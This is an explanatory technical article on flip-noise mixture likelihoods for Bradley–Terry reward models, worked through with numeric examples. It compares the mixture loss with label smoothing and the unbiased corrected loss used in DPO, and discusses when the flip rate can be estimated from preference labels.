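# Flip-noise mixture likelihoods for Bradley–Terry reward models

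## Preference labels, the Bradley–Terry model and flipped labels

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer to a prompt or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. Developers use the score to train another system when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. They fit the reward model to comparisons, in which an annotator looks at two responses and picks one. The dataset stores each pair with the choice as its label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) used this method to train agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, with annotators comparing clips one to two seconds long, and it has since become a common way to train language models.

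Some stored choices are wrong because the annotator wasn't looking or hit the wrong button, or because a script swapped two columns. A flip-noise mixture likelihood allows for such errors when fitting a reward model. It takes the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of comparisons, and adds one parameter for the probability that a stored choice is reversed. This parameter is easy to misinterpret because the Bradley–Terry model already includes randomness.

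### From rewards to choice probabilities

Call the reward function r. For each comparison, the margin z is the reward of the response recorded as preferred minus the reward of the other one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the margin into a probability for the recorded choice:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals one half at z = 0 and approaches 1 for large positive margins and 0 for large negative ones. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 1. The formula comes from work on ranking competitors. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, unaware of his work, described it again in 1952 (Jerdee and Newman, 2023, *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*).

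Fitting the reward model means looking for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Training does this by minimizing the log loss, −log p, averaged over all comparisons.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.00 and response B a score of 1.15. If the dataset records A as preferred, the margin is 0.85, p is about 0.70 and the log loss is 0.36. If it records B, the margin is −0.85, p is about 0.30 and the loss is 1.21. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the margins, probabilities and losses unchanged, so comparisons give information about differences in reward but not about where zero lies.

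### Upsets that fade and slips that do not

In this example the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will choose B, the response with the lower reward, 30 times in 100. These choices need not be mistakes. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that leads to the model's formula. Each response has a fixed utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, so an annotator who picks B does prefer B. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry model.

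Such upsets can be common. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model with no recording errors, and 33.6% of them marked the lower-reward response as preferred.

These upsets are distinctive because they become rarer as the margin grows. When one response leads by 2, the other still wins 12% of the time; when it leads by 6, the other wins about once in 400 comparisons. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, makes the same point through the likelihood. Reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by exactly the size of the margin. A reversal on a close pair therefore barely changes the log-likelihood and is to be expected, while a reversal on a distant pair is strong evidence that the judge erred.

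Inattention produces a different pattern of errors. Someone who clicks without reading will be wrong as often on a good answer paired with gibberish as on two near-identical answers. Researchers who measure perception have long dealt with such trials, which they call lapses. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, modelled a lapse as a trial on which the participant answers correctly with probability 0.5, however strong the stimulus. They reported that lapse rates for trained adults are rarely near 5%. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, gave each trial a hidden attention variable that determines whether the response depends on the stimulus. In such a model, accuracy levels off below 100% even on the easiest trials.

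Shrinking all the rewards makes upsets more likely by reducing the margins, but it does not absorb the slips, as Jerdee and Newman's treatment of games shows. They generalize the Bradley–Terry curve in two ways. Stretching it horizontally changes how fast the stronger side's chances rise with its lead, but the curve still reaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. Compressing it vertically leaves a fixed chance of an upset against even an infinitely good opponent, and they reserve the word "luck" for that chance. Slips need this vertical compression, and rescaling the rewards only stretches the curve horizontally. Without the compression, a single misclick on a lopsided pair either remains very improbable under the fitted model or pulls together two rewards that belong far apart.

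### What counts as a flip

A flip is a reversal of the choice that the annotator's preferences produced. The model first draws a choice with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, then records the opposite choice with probability ε, the flip rate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from simulated teachers, generates labels in this order, and the theory in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same order.

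A record that favours the lower-reward response may be a genuine upset or an accidental flip. A flip can also turn an upset into a record that agrees with the rewards, so we cannot identify flips just by checking which records disagree with the rewards.

Suppose annotators make 100 comparisons like the one above, with p = 0.7 for the higher-reward response A, and choose A in 70 and B in 30. With a flip rate of 0.1, 7 of the 70 choices of A are recorded as B, and 3 of the 30 choices of B are recorded as A. The dataset then holds 66 records for A and 34 for B, so the ten flips raise B's count by only four. Of the records for B, 27 are genuine choices and 7, about one in five, are flips.

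On clearer pairs the proportions change quickly. The table keeps the flip rate at 0.1 and varies the lead of the higher-reward response.

| Lead in reward | Lower-reward response chosen | Lower-reward response recorded | Share of those records that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 10% | 98% |

When the reward difference is 6, nearly every label favoring the lower-reward response is a flip, so defining a flip as any such label causes little error. That definition is exact only when the choice before flipping is deterministic. The simulated "Mistake" teacher in *B-Pref* meets this condition because it always prefers the segment with the higher reward and then errs with probability 0.1. Results with such a teacher concern a simpler problem than flips applied to Bradley–Terry choices.

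The literature also uses "flipping" loosely, for errors that depend on the margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for example, has an experiment with "margin-dependent label flipping", in which labels are often wrong for close pairs but hardly ever for clear ones. Under the definition used here, these errors are ordinary Bradley–Terry upsets at a higher temperature, which scales the margins down.

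### The mixture likelihood in two forms

The probability of a recorded label now follows by counting the ways in which it can arise. Either the annotator made that choice and the dataset kept it, or the annotator made the other choice and a flip reversed it:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This is the mixture likelihood. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, it gives q = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66, as in the count above. While p can take any value between 0 and 1, q stays between ε and 1 − ε, so no recorded label has a probability below ε. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to fit a reward to experts' choices between crystals.

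Other authors start from a different story, in which the annotator sometimes answers by tossing a fair coin. If that happens with probability λ, the random-response rate, the recorded label has probability

q = λ/2 + (1 − λ)p

Jerdee and Newman write their luck parameter this way to describe a contest that chance alone sometimes decides. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the same form for language models, which may state that they are picking at random when forced to choose in a hard ethical case.

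Substituting λ = 2ε into the second formula gives ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is the first formula. The factor of two arises because half of all coin tosses match the choice the annotator would have made, and the other half reverse it. Both models give every possible dataset the same probability, so no number of labels could distinguish them.

The factor of two matters when comparing numbers across papers. A 10% random-response rate, the value assumed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, is a 5% flip rate. The same confusion can arise in perception research. *Psychophysics with children* estimates the lapse rate by doubling the proportion of errors on easy "catch" trials, to allow for lucky guesses. Witton and colleagues report that children aged 7 to 12 got 19% of such trials wrong, and they give 19% as a realistic lapse rate. If 50/50 guessing caused all those errors, the lapse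 rate by their own definition would be 38%.

The two forms differ only for flip rates above one half. A random-response rate cannot exceed 1, which corresponds to a flip rate of one half, where q equals one half for every pair and the labels carry no information. The reversal form also allows higher flip rates, which describe annotators who reverse the label more often than not. But a flip rate of ε with one set of rewards gives the same likelihood as a flip rate of 1 − ε with every reward's sign reversed. Okabe and colleagues follow the usual convention of taking ε below one half.

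### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that flips are independent of one another, symmetric, and unrelated to the content of the pair.

Label flips are not independent if a faulty export reverses a whole batch at once. The average flip rate might still be right, but the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of individual labels, so it would treat one fault as hundreds of independent flips.

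Symmetry means that choices of A and choices of B are equally likely to be flipped in the record. Bak and Pillow do not assume this, so their observers may favour one response when they lapse. For example, a bored annotator might always click on the left. Randomising which response appears on the left largely removes this asymmetry, because the annotator then picks the better response half the time.

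The strongest assumption is that the flip rate does not depend on content, which rules out a higher rate for long answers, technical subjects or badly worded prompts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits annotation error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and situational noise that varies between sessions. Only the situational noise resembles a flip. The probability p already accounts for difficulty that comes from two responses being almost equally good, but the formula does not account for difficulty that makes people err more at the same margin. Okabe and colleagues give both lapses of attention and close calls between similar band structures as reasons to allow for reversed labels, though strictly only the lapses belong in ε.

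### DPO and the choice of flip rate

Several of the results on flipped labels concern direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for fitting a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward for a response is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a frozen reference model. The difference between two such rewards serves as the Bradley–Terry margin. The rest of the mixture stays the same, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula for q with this margin in place of z.

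Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate ε as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Okabe and colleagues instead learn one rate for the whole dataset from the labels. Learning a separate rate for each annotator gives the likelihood of Crowd-BT, a ranking method from 2013, as Luo and colleagues point out. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) compare that likelihood with an alternative in which the margin is multiplied by a factor specific to each annotator, so that unreliable annotators still err less on clear pairs than on close ones.

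## What the mixture likelihood does in training

Suppose the developers already know the flip rate ε. (Learning it from the labels is a harder problem.) They can then replace the log loss −log p with the negative logarithm of the mixture likelihood:

L = −log q = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)p]

Switching to the mixture likelihood leaves the reward function and its margins unchanged, so it takes about one line of code. It has little effect on most labels but a large effect on those that contradict the reward model's ranking.

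### A ceiling on the loss and a vanishing gradient

Since q never falls below ε, the loss on any label is at most −log ε, which is 3.00 for a flip rate of 0.05, whereas the log loss has no upper bound. The mixture loss also never falls below −log(1 − ε), or 0.05 at this flip rate, because even a label that fits the rewards perfectly had some chance of being flipped.

The gradient determines how far one label moves the rewards. As z changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), and q changes at (1 − 2ε) times that rate. Dividing by q gives the size of the gradient of −log q:

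(1 − 2ε) p(1 − p) / q

For the log loss, the corresponding quantity is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the model assigns the label less probability. The mixture gradient approaches 0 instead, because its numerator shrinks with p while its denominator stays above ε. The table compares the two at ε = 0.05, and its last column gives the probability that the label was flipped.

| Margin z | Log loss | Its gradient | Mixture loss | Its gradient | Flip posterior τ |
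|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.85 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

At z = −4, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.018. The mixture raises this to q = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.066 and cuts the label's influence on the reward to a quarter of what it would be without the mixture. At z = −8, the label has almost no influence. Labels that only mildly contradict the model keep most of their influence. The mixture gradient peaks at 0.63, where z = ½ log(ε/(1 − ε)), which is −1.47 here.

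Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, criticize DPO for giving more gradient weight to labels that disagree more with the implicit reward, which amplifies the damage when the label is wrong. Like the mixture likelihood, their loss reduces the weight of strongly contradicted labels, though it is not itself a likelihood. At their usual setting the weight levels off at about a quarter of its maximum, whereas the mixture gradient keeps falling to zero.

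Okabe and colleagues keep the mixture q but replace the logarithm with a Hölder score, a loss that tends to −log q as its exponent γ goes to 0. With their γ of 0.3, the loss ceiling at ε = 0.05 would be 2.53 instead of 3.00. The score stays finite even at a flip rate of zero, so it partly protects against bad labels that the flip model does not describe.

### The flip posterior and EM

The share of q that comes from flips is the flip posterior:

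τ = ε(1 − p) / q

This is Bayes' rule, and Okabe and colleagues use it to score individual labels. It becomes simpler in log-odds:

log[τ/(1 − τ)] = log[ε/(1 − ε)] − z

For ε = 0.05, the prior log-odds that a label was flipped are −2.94. A margin of −4 adds 4 to the log-odds, giving 1.06, or a flip probability of 0.74. A flip is more likely than not when the margin is below −2.94.

The posterior also explains the gradient. Suppose we compute τ for a label, hold it fixed, and train with the ordinary log loss on a soft label that gives weight 1 − τ to the recorded choice and τ to its reverse:

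−(1 − τ) log p − τ log(1 − p)

The gradient of this loss has size (1 − τ) − p. Since 1 − τ = (1 − ε)p/q, it equals p(1 − ε − q)/q. Substituting 1 − ε − q = (1 − 2ε)(1 − p) gives (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)/q, which is the mixture gradient. At z = −4, the soft label is 0.26 and the model's probability is 0.02, so the gradient has size 0.24, as in the table.

Expectation–maximization (EM) alternates between inferring the hidden flips from the current rewards and refitting the rewards to the resulting soft labels. Running each refit to convergence would take a lot of compute for a large neural network. Gradient descent on −log q amounts to a version of EM that takes a single step on the soft labels before recomputing τ, and the programmer never has to compute τ explicitly.

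The model in which the annotator sometimes tosses a coin gives the same gradient. In that model, (1 − 2ε)p/q is the probability, given the label, that the annotator judged the pair instead of tossing a coin. Multiplying the log-loss gradient 1 − p by this probability gives the mixture gradient, so each label is weighted by the probability that it reflects a real judgment. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) builds an EM algorithm on a similar hidden variable, which records whether a comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model and has a different probability for each rater. It also treats each comparison as a race between two random arrival times, which gives every EM update a closed form, though this does not carry over to neural reward models.

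On close pairs, τ is weak evidence of whether a label was flipped. Suppose the flip rate is 0.3 and annotators choose the better response 60% of the time. A label for the worse response then has a flip posterior of 0.39, and a label for the better response has one of 0.22. These values are too close together to be used for cleaning a dataset. Liang and colleagues prove a related limit for DPO trained with the ordinary loss. In the same example, the model's predicted probabilities must come within 0.04 of their final values before a flipped label is guaranteed to have a higher loss than a correct one. The mixture loss does not require deciding which labels are flipped, because it only adjusts their weights, and it adjusts them little on close pairs.

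### Correct labels that lose their influence

The log loss is convex in the margin, so if the reward is also linear in its parameters, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution. The mixture loss is convex only above its steepest point, which is at a margin of −1.47 when ε = 0.05. Below that point the loss flattens towards its upper limit, so a correct label there does little to correct the model.

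In a simple example, the reward is a single weight w times one feature of the response, and there are ten labels. Nine labels are correct, and in each of them the feature is 4 higher for the response recorded as preferred than for the other response. The tenth label is flipped, and the feature is 1 lower for the response recorded as preferred. The weight should be positive, and gradient descent on the mixture loss raises it from w = 0.

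If training instead starts at w = −2.5, the nine correct labels have margins of −10, and their combined pull on w is 0.03. The flipped label has a margin of 2.5 and a pull of 0.07 in the other direction. So w becomes more negative, τ for the nine correct labels approaches 1, and the model ends up treating them as flips. With the log loss, the combined pull of the nine labels would be 36, and w would recover at once.

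This start is extreme. If a reward model's margins begin near zero, each label gives a gradient of 0.45 instead of 0.50, so early training is much like ordinary training. A label loses its influence only after the model has learned something from other labels. A model that starts from rewards fitted to different preferences may not have this protection. The trap also depends on pairs sharing parameters. If a pair has its own free margin and many labels, the average mixture loss has only one minimum, and a bad start just slows training.

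Memorization causes the opposite problem. For any single label, flipped or not, the mixture loss keeps falling as the margin rises. A network large enough to fit one flipped label without changing its other predictions will therefore raise that label's margin, and τ for the label then drops to nearly zero. The mixture helps only when other comparisons keep the margin low. This is a practical concern because Okabe and colleagues found that their reward fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly.

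### What the ordinary loss learns from flipped labels

To see what the mixture corrects, consider what happens when developers ignore the flips. Let p* be the true probability that annotators choose response A over B. The dataset records A with probability q* = ε + (1 − 2ε)p*. With many labels, the average log loss is

−q* log p − (1 − q*) log(1 − p)

and it reaches its minimum at p = q*. The model has learned the frequencies in the records, which differ from the frequencies of the annotators' choices by

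|q* − p*| = 2ε |p* − ½|

Liang and colleagues prove this for DPO. Flips move every probability towards one half, and the clearest preferences move furthest. With a true margin of 4 and a flip rate ε of 0.05, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.934 and the fitted margin falls from 4 to 2.65. At this flip rate, the fitted margin cannot exceed log[(1 − ε)/ε] = 2.94, however clear the preference.

Every strictly proper loss, not just the log loss, leads to q* on flipped data. A loss is strictly proper if its average is smallest only when the model outputs the true probability of the label, and after flipping, the true probability of the recorded label is q*. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) analyses random flips in these terms and suggests that strictly proper losses are not robust to any amount of this noise. The mixture loss also uses a proper loss, but it passes p through the flip formula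 before comparing it with the label.

The shrinkage seems harmless if the only aim is to say which response in a pair is better, because for any flip rate below one half, q* is above one half exactly when p* is. So if each pair had its own free probability, ordinary training would order every pair correctly.

A reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot set the margin for each pair independently. The margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Margins shrunk by label flips do not add up this way, because flips shrink a large margin by more than the total amount they shrink the two smaller margins.

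This shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses even with unlimited data. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true rewards of 6 for A, 5 for B, 2.5 for D and 0 for C. Annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C many times each, and 5% of the labels are flipped. Ordinary training shrinks the margin of 6 between A and C to 2.90, and each of the two margins of 2.5 to 2.01, so B ends up 4.02 above C. The fitted rewards place B above A by 1.12, although A's true reward is higher by 1. The mixture loss recovers the true rewards. Enough direct comparisons of A with B would also restore the order, but a dataset may not contain them.

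Reward models that are linear in fixed features can do worse still. The difference between two such rewards is a linear function, so fitting them with the log loss is a form of logistic regression. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) discusses a theorem by Long and Servedio about fitting linear functions with convex potentials, which are convex losses that, like the log loss, decrease toward zero as the margin grows. For any nonzero flip rate, Long and Servedio constructed data that a linear function can classify perfectly, but on which minimizing any convex potential after random flips does no better than guessing.

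The theorem shows that such data exist, not that they are common, and it requires the restriction to linear functions. Later papers often omit this restriction when citing the theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including the claim that Long and Servedio proved that no convex potential loss is robust to symmetric noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that the problem disappears when the class of functions is unrestricted, though richer classes need more data.

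On Long and Servedio's data, the mixture loss with the right flip rate approaches its lowest value as the linear function that separates the classes is scaled up. Scaling brings q to 1 − ε for every correct label, which is exactly how often the records are correct, so no other function can achieve a lower average loss. Gradient descent still has to find this solution. Non-convexity alone doesn't guarantee success, because van Rooyen and colleagues also present evidence that some non-convex losses fail with linear functions.

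### Label smoothing applies the noise twice

Two other losses use a known flip rate, and developers can easily confuse both with the mixture. The conservative loss is ordinary label smoothing. It gives fixed weights to the recorded label and its reverse:

−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the conservative loss from the mixture by Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so −log q never exceeds the conservative loss. At z = −4, −log q is 2.72 and the conservative loss is 3.82.

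The bound is loose there because the conservative loss gives every label the same probability ε of being flipped, even a label that the rewards strongly contradict. EM also minimizes an upper bound on −log q, but it infers a separate flip probability τ for each label. Fixing τ at ε for all labels removes that inference step and gives the conservative loss.

The conservative gradient is 1 − ε − p. At z = −4 it is 0.93, only slightly less than the 0.98 of the log loss. At z = 4 it is −0.03, so a label that agrees with the model pulls the margin down. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains that the log loss pushes the model's probability towards 1, while the conservative loss fits a soft label and stops when the probability matches it.

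Stopping there is right if the soft label is an estimate of the true choice probability for that pair, such as the share of a large panel that preferred A. It is wrong when the labels are single choices that already contain flips. Smoothing such labels adds a second round of noise to the first. With many labels, the fitted probability becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)q*

For a true margin of 4 and ε = 0.05, this probability is 0.890, which corresponds to a margin of only 2.10. Training with the log loss and ignoring the flips would give a margin of 2.65.

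Liang and colleagues show that a flip rate of η in the data and an assumed flip rate of ε in the loss act together like a single flip rate of η + ε − 2ηε, which is 0.095 when both are 0.05. Their printed formula for the conservative loss swaps the two weights, but their conclusion that the loss is not noise-tolerant still holds. Label smoothing does not undo flips, though it may still be useful for keeping margins from growing without limit.

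### The unbiased corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different remedy, which subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it. Writing ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the log loss, the unbiased corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, this simplifies to

ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

It is the log loss minus a straight line, so it is still convex in the margin. For ε = 0.05, the line has a slope of 1/18.

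The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the log loss on the unflipped label. For example, a label that agrees with a margin of 4 before any flip has a log loss of 0.018. With probability 0.95 the label stays the same and the corrected loss is −0.204, and with probability 0.05 it flips and the corrected loss is 4.240. The average is −0.194 + 0.212 = 0.018. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this equality holds for all parameter values.

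The corrected loss on an individual label, however, has no lower bound. Once the log loss is close to zero, each further unit of margin still reduces the corrected loss by 1/18. Training a network that can raise the margin of a single label without affecting the others will therefore drive the loss to minus infinity. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that the parameters and rewards are bounded. In practice, developers would need regularization or early stopping.

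The loss also varies a lot from one flip to the next. In the example, it has a mean of 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.97. Chowdhury and colleagues give the variance before division by 1 − 2ε. With the Bradley–Terry log loss, this variance is ε(1 − ε)z², so the variation grows with the margin.

The corrected loss has a larger gradient than the log loss, by the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), for every label. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that training therefore moves faster in the right direction on correct labels and in the wrong direction on flipped ones, and that the net effect is an improvement because fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The mixture loss reduces the influence of a suspicious label, while under the corrected loss other labels have to cancel that influence.

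The table compares the four losses at a flip rate of 0.05. A positive gradient raises the margin of the recorded label. The last column gives the margin each loss recovers from a very large number of labels on a pair whose true margin is 4.

| Loss | Gradient at z = 4 | Gradient at z = −4 | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.018 | 0.98 | 2.65 |
| Conservative | −0.032 | 0.93 | 2.10 |
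| Unbiased corrected | 0.074 | 1.04 | 4 |
| Mixture | 0.017 | 0.24 | 4 |

The corrected loss is convex, which is consistent with Long and Servedio's theorem because the theorem covers only losses that stay above zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues' "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is a straight line in the margin z and also falls below zero. They prove that it is the only convex loss, up to scaling and shifting, that meets a strong definition of robustness to flips. If we multiply the corrected loss by 1 − 2ε, it approaches such a line as the flip rate ε approaches one half.

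### Is the mixture loss biased?

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the mixture loss and the conservative loss both introduce bias, because their average over flips differs from the log loss on the unflipped labels. They introduce the corrected loss to correct this. They add that flips change the log-odds of a preference, which ideally would be the same with and without noise.

The first statement is correct. In the example with a margin of 4, the mixture loss averages 0.95 × 0.068 + 0.05 × 2.715 = 0.20, and the log loss on the unflipped label is 0.018. But the purpose of training is to find the rewards that minimize the loss, and the same rewards can minimize two losses whose values differ everywhere.

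Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, had already proved that two corrected losses have the same minimizer on noisy labels as the original loss has on clean labels. Their proof covers classifiers with any number of classes and a known table of probabilities for mistaking one class for another. The "forward" correction applies this table to the model's predictions before computing the loss. With two classes and symmetric flips, it is the mixture loss. The "backward" correction applies the inverse of the table to the losses, which gives the unbiased corrected loss.

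For comparisons the proof is short. The average mixture loss is

−q* log q − (1 − q*) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = q*. Since q rises steadily with p, only one value of p gives q = q*, and that value is p*. The conservative loss fails this test, as its fitted margin of 2.10 shows, so it is misleading to describe both losses as biased in the same sense.

The argument about log-odds fails for a similar reason. The log-odds of the recorded labels are closer to zero than those of the choices, and a model that predicts the recorded labels should reproduce this. The mixture predicts those labels with q and uses the rewards to compute p, the probability of the choice before any flip. When developers later train another system with the reward model, they use the rewards and leave out the flips.

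Part of the objection still holds. Patrini and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the forward correction is weaker than unbiasedness, because it covers only the minimizer and assumes a sufficiently expressive model. Averaged over the label noise, the corrected loss equals the log loss on clean labels for every reward function, including the wrong ones. If the true reward lies outside the class that the developers can fit, the corrected loss therefore still has the same minimizer on average as the log loss on clean labels, while the mixture may have a different one. The clean-label minimizer isn't necessarily the reward function that ranks responses best. Chowdhury and colleagues also use the corrected loss's unbiasedness to prove their error bounds.

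With finite data, the corrected loss varies so much that having the correct average helps less. Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on image and text classification with artificially corrupted labels, and the forward one did better overall. They consider it an important practical advantage that the forward correction doesn't require explicitly inverting a matrix. Their experiments did not involve preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

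Neither loss tolerates a wrong flip rate well. Both solve q* = ε + (1 − 2ε)p for p, using the ε that the developers supply. In the example with a true margin of 4 and a true flip rate of 0.05, assuming a rate of 0.02 gives a fitted margin of 2.98. Assuming 0.10 would require p above 1, so both losses push the margin towards infinity.

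## When the labels can reveal the flip rate

Developers rarely know the flip rate ε, so they may want to estimate it from the same labels they use to learn the rewards. Whether they can depends heavily on which responses the annotators compared. Fifty labels per pair can be enough to estimate ε in one dataset, but in another no number of labels would be enough.

### One pair leaves the flip rate open

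Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many thousands of times, and 66% of the records favour A. Solving the mixture formula q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p for the margin gives

z = log[(q − ε) / (1 − ε − q)]

Each row of the table reproduces the 66% exactly.

| Assumed flip rate ε | Choice probability p | Margin z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

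At ε = 0.34 the margin is infinite, so annotators always choose A and every recorded B is a flip. More labels would give a more precise estimate of the 66% but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

A single pair gives an upper limit on the flip rate, which cannot exceed the long-run share of the pair's records that favor the less popular response. If 98% of a very large number of records agree, the flip rate cannot be above 2%. This limit holds whatever curve maps reward margins to choice probabilities.

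### Three responses and a broken sum

With three responses, the labels can show that an assumed flip rate ε is wrong. The margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. Flips break this equality in the recorded log-odds, and the right ε is the value that restores it when the log-odds are corrected for flips.

If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, annotators choose the better response in 73.1% of comparisons between A and B or between B and C, and in 88.1% of comparisons between A and C. With a flip rate of 0.1, the recorded rates fall to 68.5% and 80.5%. In log-odds, these are 0.776 for each of the first two pairs and 1.416 for A and C. The log-odds for the first two pairs add up to 1.552, which is 0.137 more than the value for A and C. Without flips, the two would be equal.

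Correcting the frequencies for an assumed flip rate of 0.05 gives two steps of 0.873 each and a direct margin of 1.647, which is still 0.099 less than the sum of the steps. At 0.10, each step is 1 and the direct margin is 2, so the mismatch disappears. At 0.15, the correction is too large, and the direct margin exceeds the sum by 0.319.

There is also a formula for the answer. For each pair, let d be the share of records favouring the better response minus the share favouring the worse one. Since 2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2), flips multiply tanh(z/2) by 1 − 2ε to give d. The addition rule for the hyperbolic tangent then yields

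(1 − 2ε)² = d_AB · d_BC · d_AC / (d_AB + d_BC − d_AC)

In the example the three values of d are 0.3697, 0.3697 and 0.6093. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2ε is 0.8 and ε is 0.1.

With a finite number of labels, sampling error can hide the mismatch. The log-odds estimated from n labels on one pair have variance of about 1/[nq(1 − q)], and the variance of the mismatch is the sum of three such terms. The table gives the number of labels per pair at which the expected mismatch reaches twice its standard error for ε = 0.1.

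| Rewards | Records favouring the better neighbour | Records favouring A over C | Mismatch in log-odds | Labels needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 0.018 | about 160,000 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.137 | about 3,300 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.2% | 89.8% | 1.49 | about 50 |

Two standard errors is a lenient threshold, since about half of datasets of that size would still fall short of it. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 1,000 labels per pair, the mismatch has the wrong sign in about one dataset in seven, and the best-fitting flip rate is then zero. The figure of 50 is rough because the less popular response would get only five to seven labels per pair.

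### Lopsided pairs carry the information

Near a margin of zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so flips have nearly the same effect as multiplying every reward by 1 − 2ε. Margins still add up after this scaling, so the margin between A and C equals the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. The difference between flipping labels and scaling rewards comes from the bend in the curve, and for small margins it grows with roughly the cube of the margin.

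The chain is unnecessary for a very lopsided pair. If p is practically 1, each record favours the better response with probability 1 − ε, so the share of contrary records estimates the flip rate. With ε = 0.1, a hundred labels on such pairs give a standard error of 0.03. Margins of 8 and 12 produce almost the same records, so the size of the margin has to be estimated from moderately clear pairs.

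Tied pairs carry no information about flips. The derivative of q with respect to ε is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = ½, and Okabe and colleagues note that the recorded probability is then ½ for every flip rate. A tie also makes a set of three uninformative. If A and B have equal rewards, their margins over C are equal under every assumed flip rate, and the formula above becomes zero divided by zero.

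The comparisons must also form a loop, as A–B, B–C and A–C do. In the earlier example with rewards of 6 for A, 5 for B, 2.5 for D and 0 for C, suppose annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C, which form no loop. If the developers do not know the true flip rate of 0.05, any flip rate from 0 to 0.052 fits the three recorded frequencies exactly. The fitted rewards place B above A at a rate of 0 and A above B at 0.05, so even unlimited labels on these pairs could not settle whether A or B is better.

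A dataset with only two responses per prompt contains no loops, so any information about ε has to come from features the reward function shares between prompts. The estimate therefore depends on the network generalizing correctly from one prompt to another.

A similar limit applies to bad data in general. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, estimate the proportion of outliers together with the model, without describing how outliers arise. For one of their losses, evaluated at the true model parameters, the estimate in large samples is

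ε₀(1 − ρ/C)

Here ε₀ is the true proportion. C is the average, over clean observations, of the model's density raised to a small power. The tail overlap, ρ, is the same average over the outliers, and it is large when outliers resemble ordinary observations. If ρ is half of C, the method finds only half of the contamination.

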